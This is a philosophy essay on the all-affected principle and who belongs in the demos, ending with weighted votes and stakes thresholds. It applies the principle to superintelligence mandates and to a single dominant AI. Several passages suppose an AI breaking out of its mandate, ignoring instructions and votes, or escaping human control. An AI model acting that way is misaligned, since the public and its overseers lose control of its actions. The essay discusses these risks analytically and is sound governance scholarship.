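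This weakens Goodin's argument for his conclusion. He counted everyone whom any possible agenda could affect in order to avoid the circularity that recurred at the level of agendas. On the repaired reading it doesn't recur there, so he no longer has that reason to count them all. To reach several billion voters, he needs a separate claim that every conceivable agenda is among the options when somebody sets one.

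He has a decent argument for that claim, and part of it comes from the repair. Ben gets a vote on the well because he stands to lose water he might have had. But the county's money could also have paid for a well in Malawi, where people likewise lose water they might have had. Arrhenius would leave the Malawians out on the grounds that they would have had something at stake only in a different choice situation. It isn't obvious what makes that situation different. The natural answer is that the county was choosing between Ada's village and Ben's and wasn't considering Malawi.

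This answer fails to rule out that the county could also have kept Ben's village off the list. Suppose Ada sits on the committee that draws up the list, and the committee asks only where in her own village the well should go. Ben then has no stake in the choice and no vote. Under the original reading, Ada could make Ben unaffected by giving herself the well. The repaired reading still lets her do this by leaving his village off the list.

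Arrhenius can't take the list as given, because he counts control over which alternatives reach the vote as a way of influencing a decision. If the people affected ought to have influence, they ought to have some of that control too, so it matters which lists were open to whoever drew up the agenda. Ada can exclude Ben if only the lists that somebody proposed count, but counting every list that anyone could imagine leads back to Goodin's conclusion. One intermediate option is to count the lists that the county has the legal power and the means to adopt. This would keep Ben in, since the county could dig in his village, and might keep Malawi out. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, draws roughly this line, at the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take.

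## Limiting which possible effects count

A test of legal power and means is one way to limit the effects that earn people a vote. In *Abnormal Justice*, the critical theorist Nancy Fraser gives a reason to want some limit even before anyone considers the agenda. She discusses disputes in which the parties no longer agree on who may claim justice from whom. In a normal dispute, individuals seek redress from their own state and address their claims to fellow citizens. When people stop taking that for granted, they need another way to decide whose claims count. Fraser rejects the all-affected principle, an obvious candidate, because everything affects everyone through the butterfly effect.

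### Influence and interests

In chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance can grow until the whole system ends up in a different state. This is called the butterfly effect, after the popular image of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a tornado weeks later on another continent. A flood wall disturbs the air much more than a butterfly does, so if the town builds the wall instead of the swimming pool, storms a few years later will probably strike on different days and in different places all over the world. The town's choice might therefore determine whether a farmer in Peru loses her house.

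Goodin included this farmer by imagining what else the council could do with its money. Fraser's objection depends only on the wall and the pool, so it also applies to the repaired version of the actual reading. That version measures a person's stake as the difference between the best and worst options for her, which here could be a house.

But nobody could have told the farmer which option would save her house. On the evidence available when the town voted, the wall was as likely to send a storm away from her as towards her. Suppose we replace the value of each option with its expected value, E[*v*(*x*)], which is the average of the values it might turn out to have for her, weighted by how likely each one is on that evidence. Then

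expected stake = the highest E[*v*(*x*)] in C − the lowest E[*v*(*x*)] in C.

The farmer's expected stake is zero, or close to it. The people of Copenhagen had a real stake in the Barsebäck plant, because it carried a risk of accident that an empty field did not. The measure therefore separates mere causal influence from a foreseeable effect on someone's interests. This is also a good place to draw the line, because a vote helps people protect their interests only if they can tell, at least roughly, which way to cast it.

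Fraser prefers a form of the all-subjected principle, but that principle has a similar difficulty. Lagerspetz remarks that, as a middle-aged academic with very little property, he can neither obey nor disobey many of the legal duties in force in Finland. Those laws bind him, but they may matter no more to him than the laws of another country. Both principles need an account of which connections are important enough to count, and the butterfly effect seems to me to show only that they need one.

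### Counting only probable effects

Goodin considered a narrower version of his own principle, which would include only people whom a decision would probably affect. He thought this would shrink the demos only somewhat. Much of the reason is in his later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, which describes a growing capacity, "increasingly utilized", to affect people far away. For example, a rich country that dumps its surplus grain abroad is likely to affect foreign farmers. Goodin adds that long-distance influence is much older than people tend to think, citing the Hanseatic League and the Vikings.

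Small probabilities also add up. Suppose each decision by a foreign government has a one per cent chance of affecting you, independently of the others. After 100 decisions, the chance that at least one has affected you is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. You would then have a fairly good claim to vote in that government's elections, even though you would have no claim to vote on any single decision.

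For single decisions, a test of probability can exclude the wrong people. A serious accident at Barsebäck was never likely, so if "probably" means "more likely than not", the people of Copenhagen would be excluded. A lower cut-off would include them, along with many people who face an equally small chance of something trivial. How much a person stands to lose plainly matters too. Arrhenius suggests doing without a cut-off and matching people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. On most decisions, most people would then have almost no influence. That makes Goodin's conclusion less alarming, though the demos would be nearly as large as before.

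The amendment also brings back a version of the circle that sank the actual reading. The chance that a decision will affect a given person, when the set of voters is *S*, is

the sum, over all options *x*, of P(*x* wins, given *S*) × P(*x* affects her, if it wins).

The first factor depends on who votes. The villagers downstream will probably be flooded if they have no vote and spared if they have one.

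Dropping the first factor would mean counting everyone whom some option would probably affect if it won. The villagers would then get a vote whatever result is forecast, but so would the people in Peru whose roofs the council could pay for, because they would almost certainly get new roofs if the council chose to do that. They seem irrelevant because nobody on the council is likely to propose paying for their roofs. That likelihood depends on who sets the agenda, since a committee with Peruvians on it might well propose it. Past practice gives an estimate, but it comes from councils that had no Peruvians on them.

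### Foresight, authority and capacity

Hultin Rosenberg avoids this problem by considering what the state has the legal authority and capacity to do and whom that would foreseeably affect, rather than what voters are likely to choose. These conditions do not depend on how a particular vote turns out. They also give each state a single demos, whereas the plain principle seemed to require a new electorate for every decision.

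The result looks sensible for a town council. If the law lets the council build walls and pools but not clinics in Malawi, its demos includes the village downstream but not Malawians. The Swedish demos includes the Danes, because parliament could lawfully build the Barsebäck nuclear plant and anyone could foresee that an accident there might harm Copenhagen.

Hultin Rosenberg's test counts the decisions a state could take, whether or not anyone is considering them, so it remains a version of the possible reading. Under this test, a weak government, or one with narrow powers, has a fairly small demos, but a superpower has something close to a global one. The American government, for example, has the authority and the money to pay for a clinic in Malawi, and can easily foresee that the patients would benefit. It can also change its tariffs or close its borders to migrants.

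Foreseeability is also hard to apply, as lawyers have found in deciding who must pay for accidents. In 1924 a railway guard in New York pushed a passenger who was trying to board a moving train. The passenger dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked over some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further along the platform. The state's highest court ruled that the railway owed her nothing, because nobody could have foreseen that the push would endanger her. This seems harsh on Palsgraf, but the same rule would be less harsh for voting, because a registrar has to draw up the roll beforehand and could not have known to include her.

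The legal scholar Owen (2009), who is not the political philosopher David Owen, quotes the complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how finely one describes it. Anyone could foresee that lorries on the new bypass would sometimes hit people, but not that a particular lorry would hit a particular child. Owen's own account concerns the kinds of harm, hazard and person that someone "fairly ought to contemplate". The "ought" matters because, if only the effects a government had actually foreseen counted, it could shrink its demos by declining to commission studies. The standard has to be what the government could have found out with reasonable effort, and it becomes more demanding as forecasting improves.

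The condition of legal authority also has the odd consequence that people can lack a claim to a vote because the harm to them would be illegal. Suppose international law forbids the American government to hold its nuclear test where the fallout will blow into Mexico. If that puts the test outside the government's legal authority, the test gives Mexicans no claim to a vote. A defender of the condition can rightly reply that a ban, provided it holds, is worth more to Mexicans than a vote, since Americans would heavily outnumber them in a joint referendum.

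### Applying the limits to a superintelligence

Hultin Rosenberg's test is for states, but its conditions can be applied to any powerful decision-maker. The capacity condition would exclude hardly anyone from the demos of a superintelligence, because a system able to cool the planet or reorganise world trade could affect everybody. A town can't do either, which is partly why so few people need a say in what it does.

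Better foresight would mostly add people to the roll as well. A finance ministry may know that a tariff will hurt foreign growers without knowing where. A superintelligence might be able to name the valley in Peru where half the farms would fail, and the possible victims there would then be foreseeable ones. Better forecasts can also take people off the roll, for instance if they show that water from the flood wall will stop short of a village that a cautious engineer would have counted. But this keeps the roll small only when a decision leaves most people unaffected, and decisions about the climate or world trade do not.

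Even a superintelligence would probably not foresee most butterfly effects. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state keep doubling. If they double every two days, cutting the initial error a thousandfold adds only about 20 days of useful forecast, because the error grows back in about ten doublings. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than that, so the gain would be even smaller. The farmer's expected stake in the town's swimming pool therefore stays at about zero. If a system did learn to predict such effects, or to steer storms by using them, she would have an ordinary stake and an ordinary claim to a say.

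It also matters who makes the forecasts. In the lecture *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, Fraser attacks the "scientistic presumption", the idea that experts can settle whose claims count by establishing who affects whom. She associates it with utilitarian philosophers such as Peter Singer. A superintelligence would make the idea more tempting because it could establish these facts much more accurately. It might predict exactly how a policy would change a person's income, health and daily routine, but whether a change in routine should earn her a vote would still be a matter of judgment, on which people disagree. If the system settled that question while drawing up the electoral roll, it would be choosing its own voters, and few people could check its work.

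The remaining limit is legal authority, which people can make as narrow as they choose. Suppose a superintelligence has a mandate only to run the irrigation of one river valley, where 200,000 people live. It may be able to redesign the world's agriculture, but it has no authority to do so. On Hultin Rosenberg's test, the demos for its decisions is the valley's residents and anyone elsewhere whom its use of the water would foreseeably affect. According to the blog's notes on his 2007 paper, Goodin saw a similar choice for ordinary democracies, in which a consistent theory either lets an electorate decide everything, which calls for including everyone, or strictly limits it to matters in which its own members have a direct interest.

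### Whether a limit on paper counts

The irrigation system's mandate is a set of instructions. If the system is powerful enough to ignore them, it is not obvious that they should reduce how many people can claim a say.

There is a good case for excluding effects that could come about only through unlawful action. Most armies could overthrow their own governments, and police officers could break into almost any house. Nobody concludes that householders should get a vote on burglaries by the police. The law already forbids them, and householders need someone to enforce it. Hultin Rosenberg's test requires authority as well as capacity, so the power to do something unlawful to people does not give them a place in the demos. A vote would also be a poor defence against a superintelligence that breaks its mandate. Votes control such a system only as long as it defers to them, and one that has stopped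 obeying its instructions has no reason to respect the result of a vote.

The opposite answer is that people beyond the valley may still be owed a say, because a superintelligence could be harder to stop than a police force. Courts, rival agencies and an angry public can usually stop the police. If nothing outside the superintelligence could stop it, people beyond the valley would depend on it to continue keeping to its limit. Republican political philosophers, who think of freedom as not being at anyone's mercy, similarly argue that a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still not free, even though the master's restraint is real. Arrhenius, in a footnote prompted by Goodin, considers people bound by a law that nobody could enforce, and guesses that this should not be enough to give them a say. By the same reasoning, a limit that nobody could enforce may not be enough to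 deny people a say.

The parallel is not exact, because a limit that a system reliably obeys protects people whether or not anyone could enforce it. The risk that the system will break its limit matters a great deal, but it bears less on how the system shares out the water than on whether anyone should build and run such a system. A company or government makes that decision, normally with both the legal authority and the capacity to do so. If the system has a one in a thousand chance each year of breaking out of its mandate, everyone in the world is foreseeably exposed to that risk, much as Copenhagen was to Barsebäck. By Hultin Rosenberg's own test, they all belong in the demos for the decision to switch it on, even if only the people of the valley and their neighbours should vote on the water.

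## What changes when one system's choices reach everyone

The irrigation system's demos stayed small because its mandate was narrow. Suppose instead that people let a superintelligence run much of what governments and large companies run now, including energy, trade, medical research and the climate. A short argument then seems to lead straight to a global demos:

1. One system makes the decisions that shape the world.
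2. Those decisions affect every person.
3. Everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
4. Therefore everyone in the world should have a say in the system's decisions.

Line 3 is the all-affected principle, which some theorists reject outright. Anyone who accepts it can reach the conclusion without the steps that made Goodin's argument controversial.

Suppose the system is going to cool the planet by half a degree, one degree or a degree and a half. Each option would change the weather for everyone. If only Americans vote, whichever option they choose will affect everyone, so Americans alone were the wrong electorate. The same is true of any other group smaller than the whole world. In the equation *S* = A(D(*S*)), the right-hand side is "everyone" whichever set of voters *S* is, so an electorate of everyone is the only solution. Writing the agenda doesn't add anybody either,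 because every possible list would lead to an option that affects everyone. Even someone who counts only actual effects must therefore accept a worldwide vote on the temperature.

The one exception is the option of leaving things as they are. If everyone votes and the majority rejects cooling, nobody's position changes, so on the original actual reading nobody should have had a vote. The repaired reading avoids this by comparing the options with one another. The argument therefore has to include some options that people reject, but only ones they were really choosing between.

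### A tram in Bergen

The claim that the system's decisions affect every person could mean that each person is affected by at least one decision, or that every decision affects every person. If the system can change the climate, the first claim is almost certainly true. But the case for giving everyone a say in all of the system's decisions requires the second. The first doesn't imply the second, just as every patient in a hospital having a doctor there doesn't mean that every doctor treats every patient.

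Suppose the Norwegian city of Bergen wants a new tram line, and the system has to choose between a route along the harbour and a tunnel behind it. The choice matters to people who live or keep shops on the harbour and to anyone who will ride the tram, but not to a bus driver in Lagos. She has a good claim to a say in whether the system cools the planet, but that doesn't give her a claim to a say on the tram. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend the view that a person's vote on a decision should be weighted only by how much that decision affects her interests, whatever weight she has on other decisions. On this view, the driver's vote on the tram would weigh nothing.

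A powerful system might well end up choosing tram routes. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses two reasons for keeping decisions local. The first is that a higher authority should take over only what lower ones can't do well. This no longer supports local control if the system does everything better than any city council, and Rost expects constant pressure to widen the system's role. The second is that communities have an interest in governing themselves, even when someone else would do it better. Bergen might decide that having a good tram matters more than choosing the route itself. But the route would affect the same people whether a council or a superintelligence chose it, so handing over the decision gives the driver no new claim to a say in it.

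### One pool of resources

The best argument for giving her one starts from the resources the tram uses. A system that runs the world economy draws on a single pool of steel, electricity, machinery and computing power. Resources it puts into a tunnel under Bergen can't go into buses in Lagos. On this argument, every use of the pool deprives everyone else of an alternative use, so even a local decision affects the whole world.

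Lagerspetz made a similar point about the town with a million dollars to spend, which could have gone to almost anyone. But no one on the town council would have proposed new roofs in Peru. A system that allocates resources for the whole world would routinely compare trams in Bergen with buses in Lagos, and would have the authority and the means to choose the buses. If it chose the trams, it would be rejecting an option it had actually considered, whereas Goodin had to imagine options that were not on the agenda.

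It is possible to estimate how much this gives the driver at stake. Suppose the tunnel costs 80 million dollars more than the harbour route. Spread evenly over eight billion people, the extra cost is one cent each. More generally, if *r*(*x*) is the amount of the pool that option *x* uses, *N* is the number of people who share the pool, and λ is the value of what one more unit would do elsewhere, then on average

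stake through the pool = λ × (the highest *r*(*x*) in C − the lowest *r*(*x*) in C) / *N*,

where C is again the choice set. If the two routes cost the same, the driver's stake is zero. The pool therefore gives outsiders a stake in how much Bergen receives, but none in what Bergen does with it, and some of the system's decisions still don't affect everyone.

The even spread is also an assumption. If Bergen chose the cheaper route, the system would presumably spend the 80 million dollars on the next project in line, perhaps a hospital in Lima, rather than give everyone a cent. A few thousand patients would gain a great deal and almost everyone else would gain nothing. If the hospital is already known to be next, only the patients and the people of Bergen have much at stake. If the next project isn't known, everyone has a small chance of benefiting, worth about a cent on average. So the single-pool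 argument gives everyone a stake by counting chances of benefit, although the argument from superintelligence had seemed not to need merely possible effects.

A cent is too little to matter to anyone, and a rule requiring a minimum stake would exclude it. But if the system made a million decisions like this in a year, the pool would be worth 10,000 dollars to each person, a large part of what the world economy now produces per head. It seems wrong for the driver to have no say over that. The natural remedy is to give her a say in the rule for sharing out the pool, since voting on each of a million decisions would take too much of her time.

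All of this assumes that resources remain scarce. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) allow that AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but they cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI can't end scarcity. In the formula, greater abundance lowers λ and so reduces the cost to outsiders. Some things, such as quiet streets beside Bergen's harbour, would remain scarce however much steel there was, but they matter mainly to people who live there or would like to.

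The argument is weaker when resources have many separate owners. If Bergen pays for the tram out of its own taxes and chooses the cheaper route, its taxpayers keep the 80 million dollars. The driver in Lagos would not have received any of it under either route. The choice may still have a minute effect on her through prices, because a tunnel adds a little to the world's demand for steel. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, argues that the all-affected principle should decide who has a say in a company, despite its very wide reach, and that this has consequences for the legitimacy of markets. The driver could also ask why Bergen should own so much and Lagos so little, which is a serious complaint about the rules of property rather than about the tram.

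A superintelligence could follow similar rules. Its mandate might give each city a fixed share of the pool to spend as its residents chose. The system would then act more like a bank with many accounts. Whether there is a single pool therefore depends on the mandate, so it is important to know who chooses the mandate.

### Building the system, instructing it and living with its decisions

People might want a say in whether to build a superintelligence, what mandate to give it, or each thing it later does. The argument for a global demos is much stronger for the first two decisions than for most of its later acts.

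In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) concentrate on whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. Lazar and Pascal complain that public debate has focused on guardrails and neglected whether people want AGI at all. A few people at very few companies are deciding whether to build it. When told that AGI is coming anyway, Lazar and Pascal answer that societies have already held back human cloning.

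If building a superintelligence is treated as a single yes-or-no decision, the difference between "some decision" and "every decision" disappears. Either choice affects everyone, since going ahead exposes them to the risk that the system escapes human control, while holding back denies them whatever cures it would have found. In practice, companies build such a system through many smaller decisions, such as how to filter its training data. Lazar and Pascal warn that a company can invite the public to contribute to some of these decisions and still control the agenda, because it chooses which ones.

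*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves open which public should decide on superintelligence. It refers to "democratic publics", in the plural, and to "we the People", which could mean Americans or everybody. It also cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Most people elsewhere may agree, but an American poll can't show that, and under the all-affected principle the other 96 per cent have as good a claim to be asked.

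Rost reports that some researchers consider developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent an impermissible imposition. If that means the consent of each person, a single refusal would be enough to stop the project, much as one Roman guardian could prevent a guardianship from ending. The all-affected principle requires only that everyone have a say, so a worldwide majority vote could satisfy it and still approve the project over the objections of three billion people.

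Setting the mandate is also a single decision that affects everyone, at least if the system is to be used for everything. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why control of the mandate would matter so much. Whoever first builds AGI has to choose a constitution for it, a document describing how it should behave. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including when the constitution is unclear or somebody wants to change it. The same document could then govern trams in Bergen, buses in Lagos and the temperature of the planet.

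Some technical writing assumes that the mandate should come from everyone. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) defines alignment as a match between the future of the universe and "the will of humanity". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to calling systems aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix argues that as a system becomes more general and reaches more people, conflicts between those people's values become more serious. This makes it more important who gets to vote. If everyone wanted much the same thing, leaving out a few billion people would hardly change the mandate, although they might still resent it.

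Forethought argues against a global demos for this decision and prefers a coalition of democratic countries. Some of its reasons are practical, such as the reluctance of the United States to give up power. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes early, because moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from a large coalition to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be true of diversity, but the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A coalition of 800 million would leave out more than seven billion people, each of whom could complain that others had settled the terms of their life.

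The note's other main worry is authoritarianism. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join a shared project, 31 per cent did. If this is a reason to leave out whole countries, however, it is hard to see why the coalition should give votes to the 31 per cent of its own citizens who agree. Forethought has identified a real danger, but constitutional limits on what any majority can do would meet it more directly than leaving people out because of how they might vote. (It describes its own conclusions as weakly held.)

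The system's later acts vary greatly in how many people they affect. Cooling the planet affects everyone, while the route of Bergen's tram does not, and a worldwide vote on the mandate is compatible with separate electorates for separate acts. Voting on a general rule in the mandate can still help decide a local matter. If the rule tells the system to choose whichever route saves the most travelling time, the driver in Lagos has helped to decide where Bergen's tram goes. She has a good claim to a say in that rule because it also applies to buses in Lagos, but she would have no such claim over a clause that dealt only with Bergen's harbour.

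### One system or several

The opening claim, that one system makes the decisions that shape the world, is a forecast. People usually expect this because AI could speed up AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next one sooner, so a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap in ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who think this plausible. For example, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that was the only one with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

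According to Forethought, the first project might use such a lead to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage any rival system. The note presents this scenario as speculative. It would require fast, sustained progress that didn't depend on outsiders, and Forethought says nobody yet knows how far these conditions would hold.

There are substantial doubts about each part of this. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that other states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before they are worth much. New ideas must also go through procurement and production, which may be much slower than research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a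 race to AGI could dominate the losers. Forethought adds that a government could take over a company that was becoming too powerful, and other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips until the leader shared its system. A long period with several powerful systems therefore seems at least as likely as rapid domination by one.

One system could also come to dominate without conquest. Lazar and Pascal think that people may gradually hand over governing because AGI does it better, first letting it carry out tasks, then choose them, and finally set society's priorities. If most countries handed their affairs to the same system, it would make the decisions that shape the world. For the demos, the number of systems depends on the number of separate mandates, so a million copies that follow one set of instructions count as one system, while two computers that answer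 to different publics count as two.

Suppose there are three systems, one American, one Chinese and one European, and each defers to its own public. The single-pool argument becomes much weaker, because each system has its own resources. But if the American system cools the planet, it still changes the weather in Lagos, so the driver there still has a claim to a say. The all-affected principle gives everyone a claim to a say in any decision that reaches everyone, whichever system makes it.

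Several systems can also produce effects that no single decision controls. Suppose the American and Chinese systems are each ready to cool the planet by one degree if the other doesn't. The temperature will then fall by a degree whatever either system does alone, so nobody has a stake in either decision by itself, but everyone has a stake in what the two systems do together. Warren argues in a 2024 chapter that where nobody is responsible for such combined effects, people should create a body that can be, and cites the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction. Here the driver would have a claim to a say in some joint arrangement between the two systems, since a vote on either one's mandate alone would do little for her.

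Competition does protect people in another way. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes an AI assistant whose makers have set it to refuse to buy meat. This doesn't coerce a customer who can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop, but if the assistant becomes the only practical way to shop, it restricts her freedom and its makers need to justify themselves to her. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest that keeping several differently aligned systems available might reduce the need for a democratic choice of values. That seems right for shopping, but changing assistants would not protect the driver from a climate that somebody else's system had altered.

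### Companies that already sell AI everywhere

Today's AI companies have some of the reach that the argument attributes to a superintelligence. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich notes that they can sell software, data and access to their models across the globe, and concludes that "the society that lives under AI is the global society". He isn't arguing for a worldwide vote. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, partly because participation uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice and partly because it duplicates existing institutions. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues reply to eight common sceptical arguments, which they regard as misconceptions.

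Even if Himmelreich is right about the global society, it doesn't follow that everyone should have a say in everything an AI company does. A company that sells in nearly every country may still mostly make decisions that affect few people, such as what to charge in Norway or how its chatbot should lay out a table. Users who dislike the result can often go to a competitor, and many other people will never notice. This resembles the tram case, but the argument for including outsiders is weaker because the company doesn't allocate the world's resources.

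A few of its decisions are different. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI could help states or other groups invent new biological weapons. If a company releases a model that can do this, it puts people at risk who have never heard of the company, and they can't escape the risk by choosing another product. The same is true if it sets out to build a superintelligence, because the driver in Lagos would have to live with the result whether or not she owned a phone.

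## Stakes thresholds and weighted votes

A tram tunnel in Bergen would cost the bus driver in Lagos about a cent, while an AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon might kill her. If any stake above zero entitles a person to a vote, she gets one on both decisions. Many people who find Goodin's worldwide electorate absurd are probably objecting to this, and there are two possible remedies. A stakes threshold excludes anyone whose stake is below a minimum size. Proportional weighting gives everyone with a stake a vote, weighted by the size of that stake.

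Thresholds and weights can give opposite answers. Suppose a superintelligence that manages water could divert a river. The 10,000 people in the valley would lose their farms, which would cost each of them 1,000 units of well-being. The 8 billion people elsewhere would each gain 0.01 units from slightly cheaper food. If everyone votes for their own interests and the threshold is one unit, the possible rules give these results:

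| Rule | Votes for diverting | Votes against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, worldwide | 8 billion | 10,000 | The river is diverted |
| One vote each, for stakes of at least one unit | 0 | 10,000 | The river stays |
| Votes weighted by stakes | 80 million | 10 million | The river is diverted |

Weighting gives each farmer 100,000 times as many votes as each outsider. The farmers still lose, because there are 800,000 outsiders for every farmer.

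### Counting only significant effects

Many statements of the all-affected principle already contain a threshold. Dahl denied a say to people whose interests a decision does not significantly affect, and Lagerspetz includes the word "significant" in his own full version. Warren counts only interests in self-development and self-determination, which also works as a threshold because it excludes trivial losses such as missing a new film when the cinema is full. He thinks Goodin's conclusion looks absurd only because it gives an equal vote to everyone affected in any way.

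A threshold naturally explains why the valley should decide about the river. No outsider has a complaint that compares with a farmer's, and someone who goes without 0.01 units may never notice. But the valley would still decide if each outsider stood to gain 0.9 units. The total gain would then be 7.2 billion units, or 720 times the valley's loss, and 10,000 people could block it because each outsider's share fell below the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since any threshold will have cases like this just below it.

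The result also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose the system diverts the river in 2,000 stages, each of which gives a farmer a stake of half a unit. Nobody's stake in any stage reaches the threshold, so the farmers lose their land without ever getting a vote. Conversely, if 200 similar diversions around the world were treated as one decision, most people would have a stake of about two units, and billions of people would get a vote. A threshold therefore needs a rule for which decisions to group together, and whoever applies that rule has considerable control over who votes. Weighted votes are harder to manipulate this way, because splitting a decision into equal stages reduces everyone's stake in the same proportion.

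Lagerspetz points out that significance is partly relative. A loss of money that would matter in most contexts may seem minor when other people's lives are at stake. The threshold could therefore be a fraction of the largest stake, say one per cent. But then a person who would lose five units gets a vote if nobody else would lose more than 500, but not if the farmers would lose 1,000. Her interests are the same in both cases, so it is odd for a principle based on interests to treat her differently.

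### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Everyone with a stake, and no one else, would get some power, so the rule determines both who belongs to the demos and how much each member's vote should count.

They think ordinary practice already roughly follows their principle. Every election so far has given outsiders a weight of zero. It makes sense to let a town decide where to put its bus stops only because the townspeople have more at stake. If democracy meant equal power for everyone, the whole world would have to vote on it. Equal votes are reasonable in a national election because the citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that their principle calls for some kind of world government, rather than that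 existing borders are right, since many issues now have worldwide consequences.

People usually defend equal votes as a way of showing equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are hardly affected outvote those with the most to lose. They aimed this argument partly at the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who had defended equal power on the grounds that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Christiano treats proportionality as the more general principle and equal power as the special case in which people's legitimate stakes are equal overall.

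Angell and Huseby argue from autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives, or at least share in directing them where a decision has to be collective. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one person and only slightly to the other two. They give no figures, but if each proposal gave one person 10 units of benefit and took 2 from each of the others, every proposal would fail by two votes to one under equal voting. If votes were weighted by stakes, every proposal would pass by 10 to 4, and each person would end up 6 units better off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe the same pattern as a paradox of referendums, in which majorities reject every proposal in a series although every voter would prefer the whole package to nothing.

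Brighouse and Fleurbaey also have an argument from outcomes, which takes the form of a short theorem. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a given person fares under option *x*. Let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* gets larger, so that a unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

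If everyone votes for their own interests, the side with more total weight wins, so its members gain more, as measured by *f*, than the others lose. The winner is therefore the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) across everyone. Options ranked by their totals can't form a cycle, so this method also avoids Condorcet's paradox.

The choice of *f* can decide what happens to the river, even when the people and the effects on them stay the same. Suppose everyone starts with 1,100 units and the diversion would leave each farmer with only 100. If a unit counts the same for everyone, the outsiders win by 80 million to 10 million. If *f* is the natural logarithm, they win by about 73,000 to 24,000. If *f*(*I*) is −1/*I*, which gives even more priority to people who are badly off, the valley wins by about 91 to 66.

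A group can also have votes without having any influence. In the simplest version of the river case, the valley has a ninth of the total weight, but it has no effect on the result if everyone else votes together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge this problem in small groups, where a voter with one vote who faces three voters with two votes each can never change the outcome. They apply proportionality to voting weights, not to any exact measure of power. Angell and Huseby have another safeguard. They combine autonomy with a principle of equal moral worth that forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. If the farms are vital interests, that principle would protect the valley even though the weighted vote would not.

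### Who measures the stakes

Asking people how much they have at stake gives them a reason to exaggerate, as Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. The valley could win the simple weighted vote by overstating its losses slightly more than eightfold. The outsiders could then restore their lead by claiming a gain of 0.1 units each, which would be hard to disprove. Someone other than the voters therefore has to measure the stakes.

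The history of weighted voting gives some reason to worry about who would benefit. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland in which a voter had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors, so the richest 13 to 20 per cent of men could dominate. Defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected people with more property more. Lagerspetz regards this as the ideology of a ruling class but concedes that it was at least consistent.

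Angell and Huseby deny that weighted votes would favour the rich in this way, because the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. A small group of poor people who stand to lose a site central to their way of life may together have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. This is a good reason not to measure stakes in money, but it leaves open how to compare the group's interest with the billionaire's. People who disagree about whether to build on the site are likely to disagree about this comparison too.

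Lagerspetz argues more generally that weighted voting assumes people have already settled what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how large the effects will be and how to balance them fairly. Ordinary politics consists largely of disputes about these questions. Giving each person one equal vote is crude, but it lets people with different answers reach a decision.

Angell and Huseby make a similar objection against Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who think a theory of justice should determine how to measure stakes. People disagree about justice, and this method would build one theory into the weights before anyone had voted on it. The different results for the river suggest how much could depend on the choice of theory. Angell and Huseby can't wholly escape the problem, since they also hold that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and somebody has to decide how much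 more.

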